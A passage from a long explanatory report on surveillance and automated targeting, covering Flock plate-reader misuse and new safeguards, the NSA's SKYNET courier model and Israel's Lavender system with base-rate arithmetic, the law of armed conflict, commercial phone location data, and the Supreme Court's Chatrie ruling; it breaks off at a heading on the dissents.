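Still, the hackers had copied one device and had not broken into Flock's cloud network. A former Secret Service cybercrime expert reached the same conclusion in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026). One camera holds pictures only of whoever passed one spot. Finding out where a car went next requires the database on Flock's servers, so a stolen police login would be much more useful than a stolen camera for learning somebody's routine.

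*Flock Has a Powerful New AI Tool for Police* (lamplighter, 2026) reproduces a December 2025 post in which Jason Koebler of 404 Media reported that Flock had left at least 60 cameras streaming openly on the internet. These cameras were designed to follow people, and the journalists used them to track themselves. Sixty cameras are a very small part of Flock's network, but anyone who found one of the streams could watch a place live.

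### What police search for

Officers who search the network choose a category of crime, such as "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". For *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, Biddle (2026) obtained search records from the police in Plano, a small town in Illinois, which contained more than 1,200 searches in that category. Departments throughout Illinois and in neighbouring states had run these searches on Plano's cameras, and so had police in Norcross, Georgia, more than 600 miles away. The Norcross search covered 6,098 camera networks at once.

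The figure counts searches rather than people, and an officer may search for the same car many times. The category also combines three offences that the logs don't separate, so some searches may have concerned teenagers out after curfew. But the records cover only searches that included Plano's cameras, so the national total must be higher. Some searches were for a specific plate and others were for people on foot.

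Other searches had equally little to do with serious crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed millions of searches and found police using plate readers for school residency checks, background checks and noise complaints. Officers have also entered "LMAO" and "idk" as the reason for a search, according to TechSpot. Such entries give supervisors little help in finding misuse. *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one case of misuse, in which a police chief tracked an ex-girlfriend. None of these officers needed AI to misuse the system, because the software had already read and stored the plates. Finding a former partner's car took one query.

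Data sharing between agencies has caused the most trouble for cities. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were running searches for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In July 2025 Berkeley's police found that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (US Customs and Border Protection). A month later an Illinois state audit found that Flock had broken state law by letting CBP search Illinois plates. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes both cases.

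Flock responded in August 2025 with a statement on immigration (Flock Safety, 2025), in which it promised to label federal agencies clearly and not to include them in statewide or nationwide searches. This stops federal agents from running such searches themselves, but it doesn't stop a local officer from running one for them as a favour, which was the route 404 Media had described.

### Stops over "suspicious" travel

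In July 2025 Jay Stanley of the ACLU noticed Flock advertising software that alerts police to suspicious patterns of movement. He criticised it in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025). One feature, Multi-State Insights, reports suspect vehicles that cameras have recorded in several states. Flock says it helps to uncover trafficking and organised shoplifting. Other features find cars that repeatedly appear together or that turn up at several locations of interest.

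A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, lets police search for people by how they move, without starting from a plate, a name or a crime, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026). The tool can also draw on arrest records, case files and data brokers' databases, and some police already use it.

Stanley returned to the subject in October 2026 with several examples of police stopping drivers because of where they had been. Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, calls many of these pretextual stops, meaning that an officer cites a minor traffic offence to hide the real reason. The examples are less uniform than the title suggests:

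| Driver | Travel that drew attention | Source of the suspicion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Knowles | A road trip through several states | Unidentified software, used by an officer who claimed to be with the FBI | The officer stopped and questioned her |
| Schott, an oilfield supplies seller | Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, and back the next day | A federal fusion centre, where agencies share intelligence | Police stopped him, and he sued and won |
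| A furniture company's driver | South Carolina to within about 100 miles of the Mexican border | The Border Patrol | Police found nothing illegal but arrested him over the cash he carried, which they seized |
| A Wisconsin man | Trips to and from Michigan, where cannabis is legal | Local police using Flock | Police targeted him for a stop |

Flock's role is clear only in the last case, and police there may have picked out the pattern themselves. Stanley thinks that Knowles may have been caught up in the Border Patrol's own monitoring programme. The accounts are good evidence that police act on travel patterns, but much weaker evidence about AI, because none of them establishes which decisions a model made and which an analyst made.

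Knowles's stop also shows how a gap in the data can lead to false suspicion. She told Stanley that the officer thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her car there. He relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. With gaps as wide as Norfolk's, a missing record is poor evidence that a car was somewhere else, even if every recorded plate is correct.

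Nobody has published a false positive rate for these alerts. Stanley chose his examples because they went wrong, and a successful drug seizure would be more likely to appear in a police press release. But smugglers are rare among drivers who cross several states, so by the earlier base-rate arithmetic, most people these alerts flag will probably be innocent.

In the Schott case, a federal jury found Bexar County liable in September 2026. Schott's lawyers said in the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) that the county ran an unconstitutional scheme of surveillance-based stops. The officer had claimed that Schott drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage showed otherwise. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on that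 false reason and on evidence that the stop came from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether police may use software to look for unusual travel. A driver would have a much harder case if the officer had waited for a real traffic offence.

### How much crime the cameras solve

Flock says its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. In a survey of its customers, over 40% said the technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles found in their area. Both figures are from Greenwood (2026), *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*.

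Neither figure shows how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras. "Supported" could cover anything from a decisive lead to a routine search. The survey asked customers, who had chosen to buy the system and may want to justify its cost. "Involved in" could include cases where police would have found the car anyway, since abandoned cars often turn up within days. Up to 60% of the customers surveyed did not report a contribution that large.

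Individual arrests are more persuasive evidence of what the cameras can do. If a camera reads a wanted suspect's plate and police stop the car minutes later, the camera clearly helped. But a company can choose which arrests to publicise. A better test would compare theft and arrest rates between similar towns with and without cameras, and an even better one would choose at random which towns get them.

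The ACLU's main statistic is that fewer than 1% of scanned vehicles have any connection to wrongdoing. This shows that the cameras record mostly innocent people, but not that they are useless, since any search for a rare stolen car will scan thousands of others. Keeping records of the other cars for weeks is harder to justify, because a camera could check each plate against the list of stolen cars and immediately delete any that didn't match. Police would then be unable to search past records after a crime, which is the ability many of them value most.

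Mistakes also count against the cameras. In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back seat. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) collects such cases from various plate-reader systems. Dozens of cases is few compared with the number of scans, but the list includes only incidents that became public. Ahmed reports that Oakland's cameras made 638 million reads in 2025. If one read in a million produced a false alert, the city's police would receive 638 false alerts a year. An officer can catch most such errors by looking at the photograph before stopping the car.

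### New safeguards, cancelled contracts and laws

The shorter retention period was one of several changes Flock announced in August 2026. Police will have to enter a case number or code for each search. A tool called Audit Assistance will look for odd behaviour, such as an officer searching for one plate under several case numbers, and the system will lock that officer out until an administrator reviews the activity. Cities will also be able to restrict outside police searches of their cameras to certain offences.

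Fortune (2026) reported that Flock would make many of these measures compulsory by 1 January 2027. Only about a third of agencies had switched on Audit Assistance voluntarily, according to Techlicious. It also notes that emergency searches won't need a case number, but the system will mark them for review.

These measures should catch some careless misuse and make it harder for an officer to repeatedly look up an ex-partner unnoticed. They will do less about searches that a department approves of. Police can attach a valid case number to a loitering investigation, and a filter by offence works only if the officer picks the right category. Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails* points to another gap, since Flock has customers other than the police.

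Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he welcomed the case-number rule but that the law should require it, rather than leave the decision to one company. Langley told the newspaper he had hoped lawmakers would make the optional safeguards compulsory, and that Flock acted because they hadn't.

Some Californian cities have stopped using Flock. Mountain View found that more than 250 agencies in the state had gained access to its data over more than a year. Its police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract. El Cerrito's council voted 3–2 in May not to renew, which the ACLU says will save $315,000 over three years. Santa Cruz also ended its contract. TechSpot reports that in another Californian city, Flock reinstalled cameras after the police had cancelled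 and removed them. Elsewhere, people have destroyed dozens of cameras.

The ACLU and the EFF sued San Jose in November 2025 over warrantless searches of plate records. The Norfolk residents' case has gone to a federal appeals court, and a later section covers the constitutional question. In an older case that dealt only with data sharing, the sheriff of Marin County, California, agreed in 2022 to stop giving plate data to ICE, CBP and other agencies outside the state.

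State laws vary widely. Washington's Driver Privacy Act, one of the strictest, limits retention to 21 days. It bans plate readers near clinics and places of worship, and it forbids police to use the data for immigration enforcement or to investigate reproductive healthcare. The ban on certain locations may protect people more than the retention limit does, since 21 days is three times what Flock now recommends. A camera outside Joan's kidney clinic would reveal her visits even if the police deleted its records every week. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that other states have considered outright bans. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawmakers unveiled a bill called the No FLOCK Act in September 2026.

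A city that cancels its Flock contract removes only its own cameras. Cameras in neighbouring towns can still record its residents' number plates when they drive through, and police there may keep those records longer and share them with anyone they choose.

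## SKYNET, Lavender and the selection of people as military targets

When software flags the wrong person in a war, the mistake can kill that person and everyone nearby, whereas police software that flags the wrong driver usually causes only a traffic stop. Most public evidence about such mistakes in war concerns two programmes. SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) project that searched Pakistan's phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender is Israeli military software that, according to officers who used it, marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants.

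### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by courier to avoid using phones, so a courier could lead an intelligence agency to people it couldn't otherwise find. The CIA found Osama bin Laden that way. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes a search for other couriers by their patterns of phone use.

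The NSA had bulk call records from Pakistan's main phone companies, though it is unclear how the agency got them. The search covered about 55 million phones that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. Software turned each phone's records into 80 measurements of its owner's travel, contacts and habits. For example, couriers travelled more than most people, so their phones connected to more masts.

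The NSA had only seven phones that it knew belonged to couriers. It trained the software on six of them and checked how easily the software could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones. The agency assumed that none of the 100,000 belonged to a courier. It repeated the test, leaving out a different courier's phone each time. The best method was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their results.

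| Method | False positive rate when it missed half the couriers | Phones already under surveillance among the 500 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% or more | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with extra examples from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 21 |

Applied to 55 million phones, even the lowest false-positive rate, 0.008%, would flag 4,400 innocent people, and a rate of 0.18% would flag 99,000. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) gave 15,000 for the 0.008% rate, but that figure uses Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones the NSA searched.

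Nobody has published the number of couriers in Pakistan. If there were 200, the software would have flagged 100 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about 2% of the people flagged would have been couriers. For half the flags to be right, there would have to be 8,800 couriers, which is far more than a secretive organisation is likely to have had.

### Patrick Ball's criticism of the test

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, told Grothoff and Porup that seven examples were too few to train or test such a model. He added that if the NSA had tested the software on the same records it used for training, the results were "ridiculously optimistic". The slides show that the NSA held back each courier's phone from the training data before looking for it, which partly answers the second objection. They don't show whether it also held back the ordinary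 phones.

Another of Ball's objections is harder to answer. The seven couriers came from one connected group, while the 100,000 other people were scattered across the country. Finding the last member of a group when you already know the other six is much easier than finding a courier in a different network. Ball also expected the software to miss any terrorist who behaved differently from the known ones.

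The figures are also less exact than they look. With only seven couriers, a measured miss rate of about half is compatible with a true rate from roughly 10% to 90%. The false positive rate of 0.008% comes from about eight phones in 100,000. The NSA reached that rate by adding phones from its own reports about couriers, but only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so it chose the extra examples partly for the behaviour that the software was supposed to discover.

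The search of all 55 million phones was a more realistic test. Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, about 33 times as many as chance would produce. The NSA took this as a sign that it was on the right track. But that ratio implies the agency was already monitoring around 70,000 phones in Pakistan, too many for all their owners to have been couriers. The Intercept found members of Pakistan's intelligence service among the top hits, as well as someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The software was evidently good at finding the sort of person the NSA already watched. It is unknown how many of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

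### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. News reports often describe the phone's score as the highest in Pakistan, but the slide doesn't show that.

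Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast, so his phone records probably did resemble a courier's. In letters found after his death, bin Laden treated Zaidan as a journalist and worried that someone might follow him to a meeting. The software seems to have recognised the pattern correctly, but the label on the slide wrongly attributed it to membership of the groups.

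The label may not have come from the software. Zaidan already had a number in a US database of suspected terrorists, which suggests the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The NSA declined to explain the entry. If analysts thought his high score confirmed the file, they may have counted the same evidence twice, because his contact with al-Qaeda probably explained both.

A common reply to critics of SKYNET is that a score was only a lead. Killing a courier destroys the trail to the people receiving the messages, so a courier is most useful alive. Anyone who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, for whatever reason, would be worth following. Another set of slides published by The Intercept shows analysts reviewing the travel reports, with the courier model as one of many inputs. Judged as a lead, Zaidan's score was a success, though it exposed a journalist's sources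 to surveillance.

Nobody has shown that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. Grothoff and Porup's headline goes further than their evidence supports, and they acknowledge in the article that they don't know what happened to people after the software flagged them. The slides describe the results as preliminary, and don't show how much high scores were checked or whether one ever helped put someone on a target list.

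The courts haven't settled this either. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that a judge dismissed a case brought for Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker, after the government invoked state secrets. The lawyer, who had also represented Zaidan, believed the United States was trying to kill Abdul Kareem. The NSA did not tell SPYSCAPE whether it still uses SKYNET or something like it.

### Strikes based on behaviour

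The CIA killed unidentified people for behaving like militants, in the signature strikes that Zenko described. In 2013 President Obama published a policy that appeared to restrict drone attacks, but Reprieve, a legal charity that opposes such attacks, says it emerged in 2015 that he had secretly allowed signature strikes to continue in Pakistan.

It is unclear how much software contributed to these strikes. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and movements. That could equally describe finding a known commander's phone or choosing a stranger by their habits. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in the Jordan Times, argues that software almost certainly recommended the strike that killed a Yemeni man's relatives, because the United States had few informants in Yemen and relied on intercepted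 signals. This inference is plausible, but it is not a record of how anyone chose the target.

Knowing a target's name doesn't prevent other mistakes. In *You Never Die Twice* (2014), Reprieve calculated that people on the US kill list took three strikes on average to kill, and asked who had died in the two that missed. The report cites an estimate of up to 4,400 deaths in as many as 486 strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, most of them unnamed. These counts are uncertain. Crisis Group points out that the officials who supplied information about strikes in Pakistan had reasons to overstate or understate civilian deaths.

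### How officers described Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, gave the first detailed account of the Lavender system. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that the army had relied heavily on the system in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that at one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, many of them junior. That figure is not the number of people the army attacked or killed.

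In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how they think the software works. It combines phone locations, camera footage, payments, family relationships and other records to give everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for their likely connection to a militant group. The army can then choose a threshold and treat everyone above it as a potential target.

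Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a large population of unknown status, and searches for people who resemble the confirmed ones. SKYNET's developers assumed that everyone else was innocent. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids that assumption but usually requires another, that the known militants are typical of militants in general.

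Suppose 1,000 men have similar calls and movements, and 40 of them are known militants. If the army thinks it knows one militant in ten, it might conclude that 400 of the 1,000 are militants. But the records would be the same if its informants had covered this group unusually well and it already knew half of the militants there, in which case the real number would be 80.

Who goes into the confirmed group also matters. Fortune (2024) reported that the training data included civil defence workers. If the software is trained to classify rescue workers as militants, it will flag other people who move and communicate like rescue workers, and more data won't correct that mistake.

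Abraham's sources said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that applied to all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so the false positive rate would be roughly 0.17%, almost the same as SKYNET's 0.18%. But Lavender's precision would be about 90%, while SKYNET's was probably below 1%, because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

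The 10% figure depends on who counts as a militant, and the sources said that the list included people with only a loose connection to an armed group. The figure also can't apply to every threshold, because if the army lowered the threshold to get more targets, the added people would have lower scores and probably a higher share of errors.

### Twenty seconds and an alert from home

One officer told Abraham that they usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

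Checking that a target is male catches few errors if the software already chooses mostly men. A useful check needs evidence the score didn't use, such as an informant's account of what the man does. Israeli doctrine called for two senior officers to confirm Khamenei's presence in Tehran, but an army can't check thousands of junior suspects that carefully unless it is willing to attack far fewer of them.

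A separate automated system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted the army when they entered their family homes, the anchor places the army used to decide where to bomb. The sources said the army often attacked at night, when the whole family was there, because suspects were easier to find at home than during military activity.

### The Israeli military's denial and later evidence

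The Israeli military told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who might be one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said it assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike separately, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

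The officers' and the military's accounts overlap in places. A database that combines intelligence on suspected militants could also rank them, whether or not the army calls it AI, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts differ most over how targets were checked. The military's statement sets out what its directives required, while the officers described what they did in the early weeks of the war, so both could be accurate if people ignored the directives.

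Records of individual decisions would help settle the matter, but the military hasn't released them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the systems. It argues that, on the available evidence, the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that it draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, who described AI-assisted targeting and phone tracking. The film presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. The larger number of witnesses makes it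 less likely that a few disgruntled officers invented the story. But one of the directors is the journalist who broke the story in 2024, and the film also uses earlier reporting, so it isn't a fully separate investigation.

Evidence about the scale of the destruction has also improved. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a UN satellite analysis that found damage to about 78% of Gaza's structures by July 2025. In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000, after long disputing the figures of Gaza's Health Ministry. Neither figure shows how many people died because of Lavender. The army also used other software, including the Gospel, which suggested buildings to attack, and it destroyed much of Gaza without needing to score individual people.

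### Wrong person, wrong role, wrong place or company

An attack on a person chosen from phone records can go wrong in three ways that better location data affect very differently.

A militant's records can lead the attacker to the wrong person if the phone has changed hands or two people share a name. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined whether phone location alone is accurate enough for targeted strikes. A more exact position would help the attacker find the phone but wouldn't show who is holding it. A long location history might help if it showed that the phone had started spending nights at a different address, but somebody would have to look for the change.

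The attacker may identify the person correctly but misunderstand their role. The phone was Zaidan's, and he did travel to meet militants. Better location data would have shown those meetings more clearly and might have raised his score. A civil defence worker who goes to bombed buildings has the same problem, because the work requires going where the fighting is. Evidence about what these people do at the places they visit would help much more than more precise location data.

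The attacker may also identify the right militant but strike the wrong place, or strike when other people are with the target. Better data help most with finding the target's location, provided the data are recent. A phone that was at home at ten in the evening may be elsewhere by two in the morning, and a strike planned from the earlier record could kill a family while the target is away. Continuous tracking would reduce this risk.

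"Where's Daddy?" could correctly place a target at home and still lead the army to bomb a house full of children. To know who else is inside, the army needs information about people it isn't looking for, some of whom have no phone. It could also use the same location data to wait until the target leaves, if it chose to.

Suppose that an army identifies the right person in 95% of attacks, judges their role correctly in 90% and locates them correctly in 90%, and that the errors are independent. All three would be right in about 77% of attacks. Perfect location data would raise this to 86%, but the other 14% would hit someone who was never a lawful target. These percentages exclude harm to civilians near a correctly chosen target.

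### Distinguishing, verifying and weighing harm

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Those planning a strike must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

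None of these duties is specific to software, and an army can breach all of them without using it. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, written after the SKYNET stories, argues that there is no inherent legal difference between a score and a tip from an informant, since either can be wrong. The legal question is how much weight a commander gives to either one. According to the article, SKYNET is unlikely to have chosen targets by itself and was more likely one of several sources.

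A score for resembling militants is still poor evidence for some legal conclusions. Just Security points out that being a terrorist or belonging to a suspect network isn't enough to make someone a lawful target. Whether someone is directly participating in fighting depends mainly on what they do, while phone records mostly show whom they know and where they go. The Israeli military's legal position is that identified members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets, as are people who take a direct part in hostilities. On that view, a militant asleep at home can be a lawful target, but the army still has to identify him correctly and count his family when it weighs the harm to civilians.

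The law is less clear about how certain an attacker must be. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian in cases of doubt. The protocol sets no percentage, so it doesn't settle whether a 10% chance of error is too much. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as quoted by Just Security, accepts that many states object to a strict reading of this rule. The ICRC asks for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". It adds that a clear rule on doubt would be desirable for conflicts that aren't between states.

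American military lawyers took a more permissive position at the time of the SKYNET debate. The Pentagon's law of war manual rejected any legal presumption that a person is a civilian, on the grounds that it might demand more certainty than war allows. Commanders instead had to decide in good faith on the information they had. The Pentagon revised this passage in 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

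What counts as feasible also depends on choices made long before a strike. An officer with hundreds of names to approve in a day may have no time for a longer check, but the army decided how many names to generate and how many officers to assign. A junior militant at home with his family is also rarely an immediate danger, so the army could often take another hour to check.

### Whether such software helps armies obey the law

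Software could make attacks more lawful. An analyst who can see every record about a suspect in one place is more likely to notice that he changed phones or left Hamas years ago. The same tools could estimate how many people are in a building. Unlike an informant, software can also be tested on thousands of past cases, which would show a commander how often it is wrong. This is roughly the Israeli military's case for its database. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026) argues that such a system had become unavoidable in the Gaza war.

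These benefits depend on what the army does with the time it saves. If software cuts an hour's work to five minutes, analysts can spend the other 55 minutes on verification or on 11 more targets. The Israeli officers' accounts suggest that the army chose more targets. Ben Daniel describes the political pressure behind that choice. Two days into the war, when the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. After 35 days the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That total includes buildings and other targets that Lavender did not choose.

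Just Security adds that armies invest far more in finding targets than in confirming who is a civilian. Eventually, analysts can look for militants with a quick search but need days to rule someone out, which makes checking that a person is a civilian look less feasible as a precaution. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when many analysts, commanders and agencies contribute to a decision. Civilians can't easily protect themselves if they don't know which ordinary habits, such as sharing a phone or visiting a nearby town, will raise their score.

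Ben Daniel, who accuses Israel of genocide, makes the broader objection that the law examines attacks one at a time, which reveals little when software supplies targets by the thousand. A commander may believe it is reasonable to approve one strike with a 90% chance of having the right person, but a commander who approves 1,000 such strikes should expect about 100 to be aimed at the wrong person. The army couldn't see this in any single file, but it could find out by checking a random sample, and could then raise the threshold or require more evidence. Making each strike more precise won't necessarily reduce deaths if it encourages the army to carry out many more strikes.

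The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says that the Pentagon has reportedly used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran and to evaluate whether attacks would be legal. One of the Pentagon's systems, Maven, uses data from data brokers as well as satellites and drones. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. A tank is easier to recognise from the air than a person's role in an armed group. The Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and ended most of its work on protecting civilians.

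Blaming the software can also hide human mistakes. On 28 February 2026 American forces struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls. Much of the coverage was about whether a chatbot had chosen the target. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that language models had nothing to do with the strike and that it resulted from decisions people had made over many years.

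## Phone location data for sale and the law on government access

Phone location data is often for sale, so buyers can get it without breaking into anyone's systems, as the intruders in Tehran and Mexico City had to. The buyers include American intelligence agencies, border authorities and the FBI. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they make a company hand over phone locations. It did not decide whether buying similar records is also a search.

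### From a weather app to a data broker

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways location data gets from an app to a broker. In one, the broker pays the app's developer to include a small piece of the broker's code, called a software development kit. If Joan lets her weather app read her location, the code can read it too, in some cases even when the app isn't open.

The other way brokers get location data is through advertising. When Joan opens the app, an automated auction sells the advertising space on her screen within milliseconds. The request for bids can include her coordinates, her internet address, the name of the app and her phone's advertising ID. Advertisers use this ID to recognise the same phone in different apps. Many companies receive the request, and those that lose the auction can still keep the data. A broker that collects locations this way doesn't need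 an agreement with the app's maker, who may not know that the broker exists.

Brokers then buy from one another. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Gravy Analytics, a large broker, got data from suppliers that had got it from other suppliers. Gravy sold mainly to businesses, and its subsidiary Venntel sold to government agencies. After several sales, Joan is unlikely to find out who holds her records.

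The records usually carry an advertising ID instead of a name, so they are pseudonymised. Positions from satellite signals are accurate to a few metres, but those estimated from an internet address may be in the wrong part of town. A buyer who mixes the two could place Joan somewhere she has never been.

### What three disclosures revealed

In December 2019 the New York Times described a file that sources had leaked to its journalists. The file held more than 50 billion location points from over 12 million phones in the United States, recorded over several months in 2016 and 2017. That is about 4,200 points per phone, and four are usually enough to single out one person.

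The journalists worked out people's names from where their phones were at night and during the working day. They identified a senior Defense Department official and followed a phone that apparently belonged to a Secret Service agent travelling with President Trump. They also noticed that a Microsoft engineer had visited Amazon's offices, the sort of departure from routine that anomaly detectors look for. He had gone for a job interview, and he confirmed that he had started a job there the next month.

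In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained a free sample from a data broker with 3.6 billion location points from Germany, covering up to 11 million advertising IDs. The journalists identified several people from their movements, including government employees. In a later investigation with WIRED, they found up to 189 devices inside Büchel air base, where the United States is believed to keep nuclear weapons, and up to 1,257 at the Grafenwöhr training area. Some phones from American bases also appeared at homes, schools and brothels, information that a foreign intelligence service could use to find people to blackmail.

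The device counts are upper limits, because a phone can be counted more than once if its owner resets its advertising ID. Some of the phones probably belonged to contractors or visitors. But someone looking for one soldier to follow or blackmail doesn't need an accurate count.

Only one of the three disclosures, the Gravy Analytics breach of January 2025, involved a break-in. A hacker published a sample of about 30 million location points. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that someone had gained access to its cloud storage. Baptiste Robert, a French security researcher, found phones in the sample at the White House, the Kremlin, the Vatican and military bases, and showed that he could track individual phones to their owners' homes. The data came from thousands of apps, including dating apps and games.

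In these investigations, people matched location traces to names by hand, without depending on AI. Language-model agents can now do this for a few dollars per trace. None of the investigations measured how often such matches are wrong, since journalists publish the ones they have confirmed.

Other buyers have harmed people with this data. In 2021 a senior American priest resigned after a Catholic news site used commercial data to link his phone to a gay dating app and gay bars. Anti-abortion groups have used location data to target people who visited Planned Parenthood clinics, according to Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*.

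### From *Carpenter* to *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection didn't cover bank records or dialled phone numbers, because customers had voluntarily given them to a company. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply it to phone-mast records. It held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's records, but didn't decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

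*Chatrie v. United States* began in May 2019, when a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which demands records of every phone in an area instead of the records of a named person. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, and by 2020 it was receiving more than 11,000 a year.

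The warrant worked in three steps. Google gave police the locations of 19 unnamed users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. The warrant gave police almost no criteria for choosing whom to pursue at the second and third steps. In a concurring opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that police had first asked for the additional movements and account details of all 19 users. The warrant did not protect the other ten, and police narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted on it as company policy.

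On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, reasoned that Google's records were more precise and more frequent than those in *Carpenter*, and that they let police look back at anyone's movements without having chosen beforehand whom to watch. She also reasoned that people used the records as a personal journal, much as they use email and calendars stored on a company's computers.

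The government argued that obtaining two hours of a person's movements reveals too little to be a search, and that people's reasonable expectations of privacy concern "repeated patterns". This would have protected a pattern of life but not the individual trips that make it up, some of which the Court also considers private. Kagan added that a time limit would be hard to apply, because if six hours were unrestricted, an officer might ask for the morning's data, wait half an hour and ask for the afternoon's.

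The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Google's location service. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly urged users to switch it on without explaining in those prompts how often or how precisely it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves agreeing to some service, so the government's rule would have left very little protected.

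Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the "reasonable expectations" test had no basis in the Constitution. He treated the location history as Chatrie's property, which Google stored for him.

### The dissents and what the Court left open

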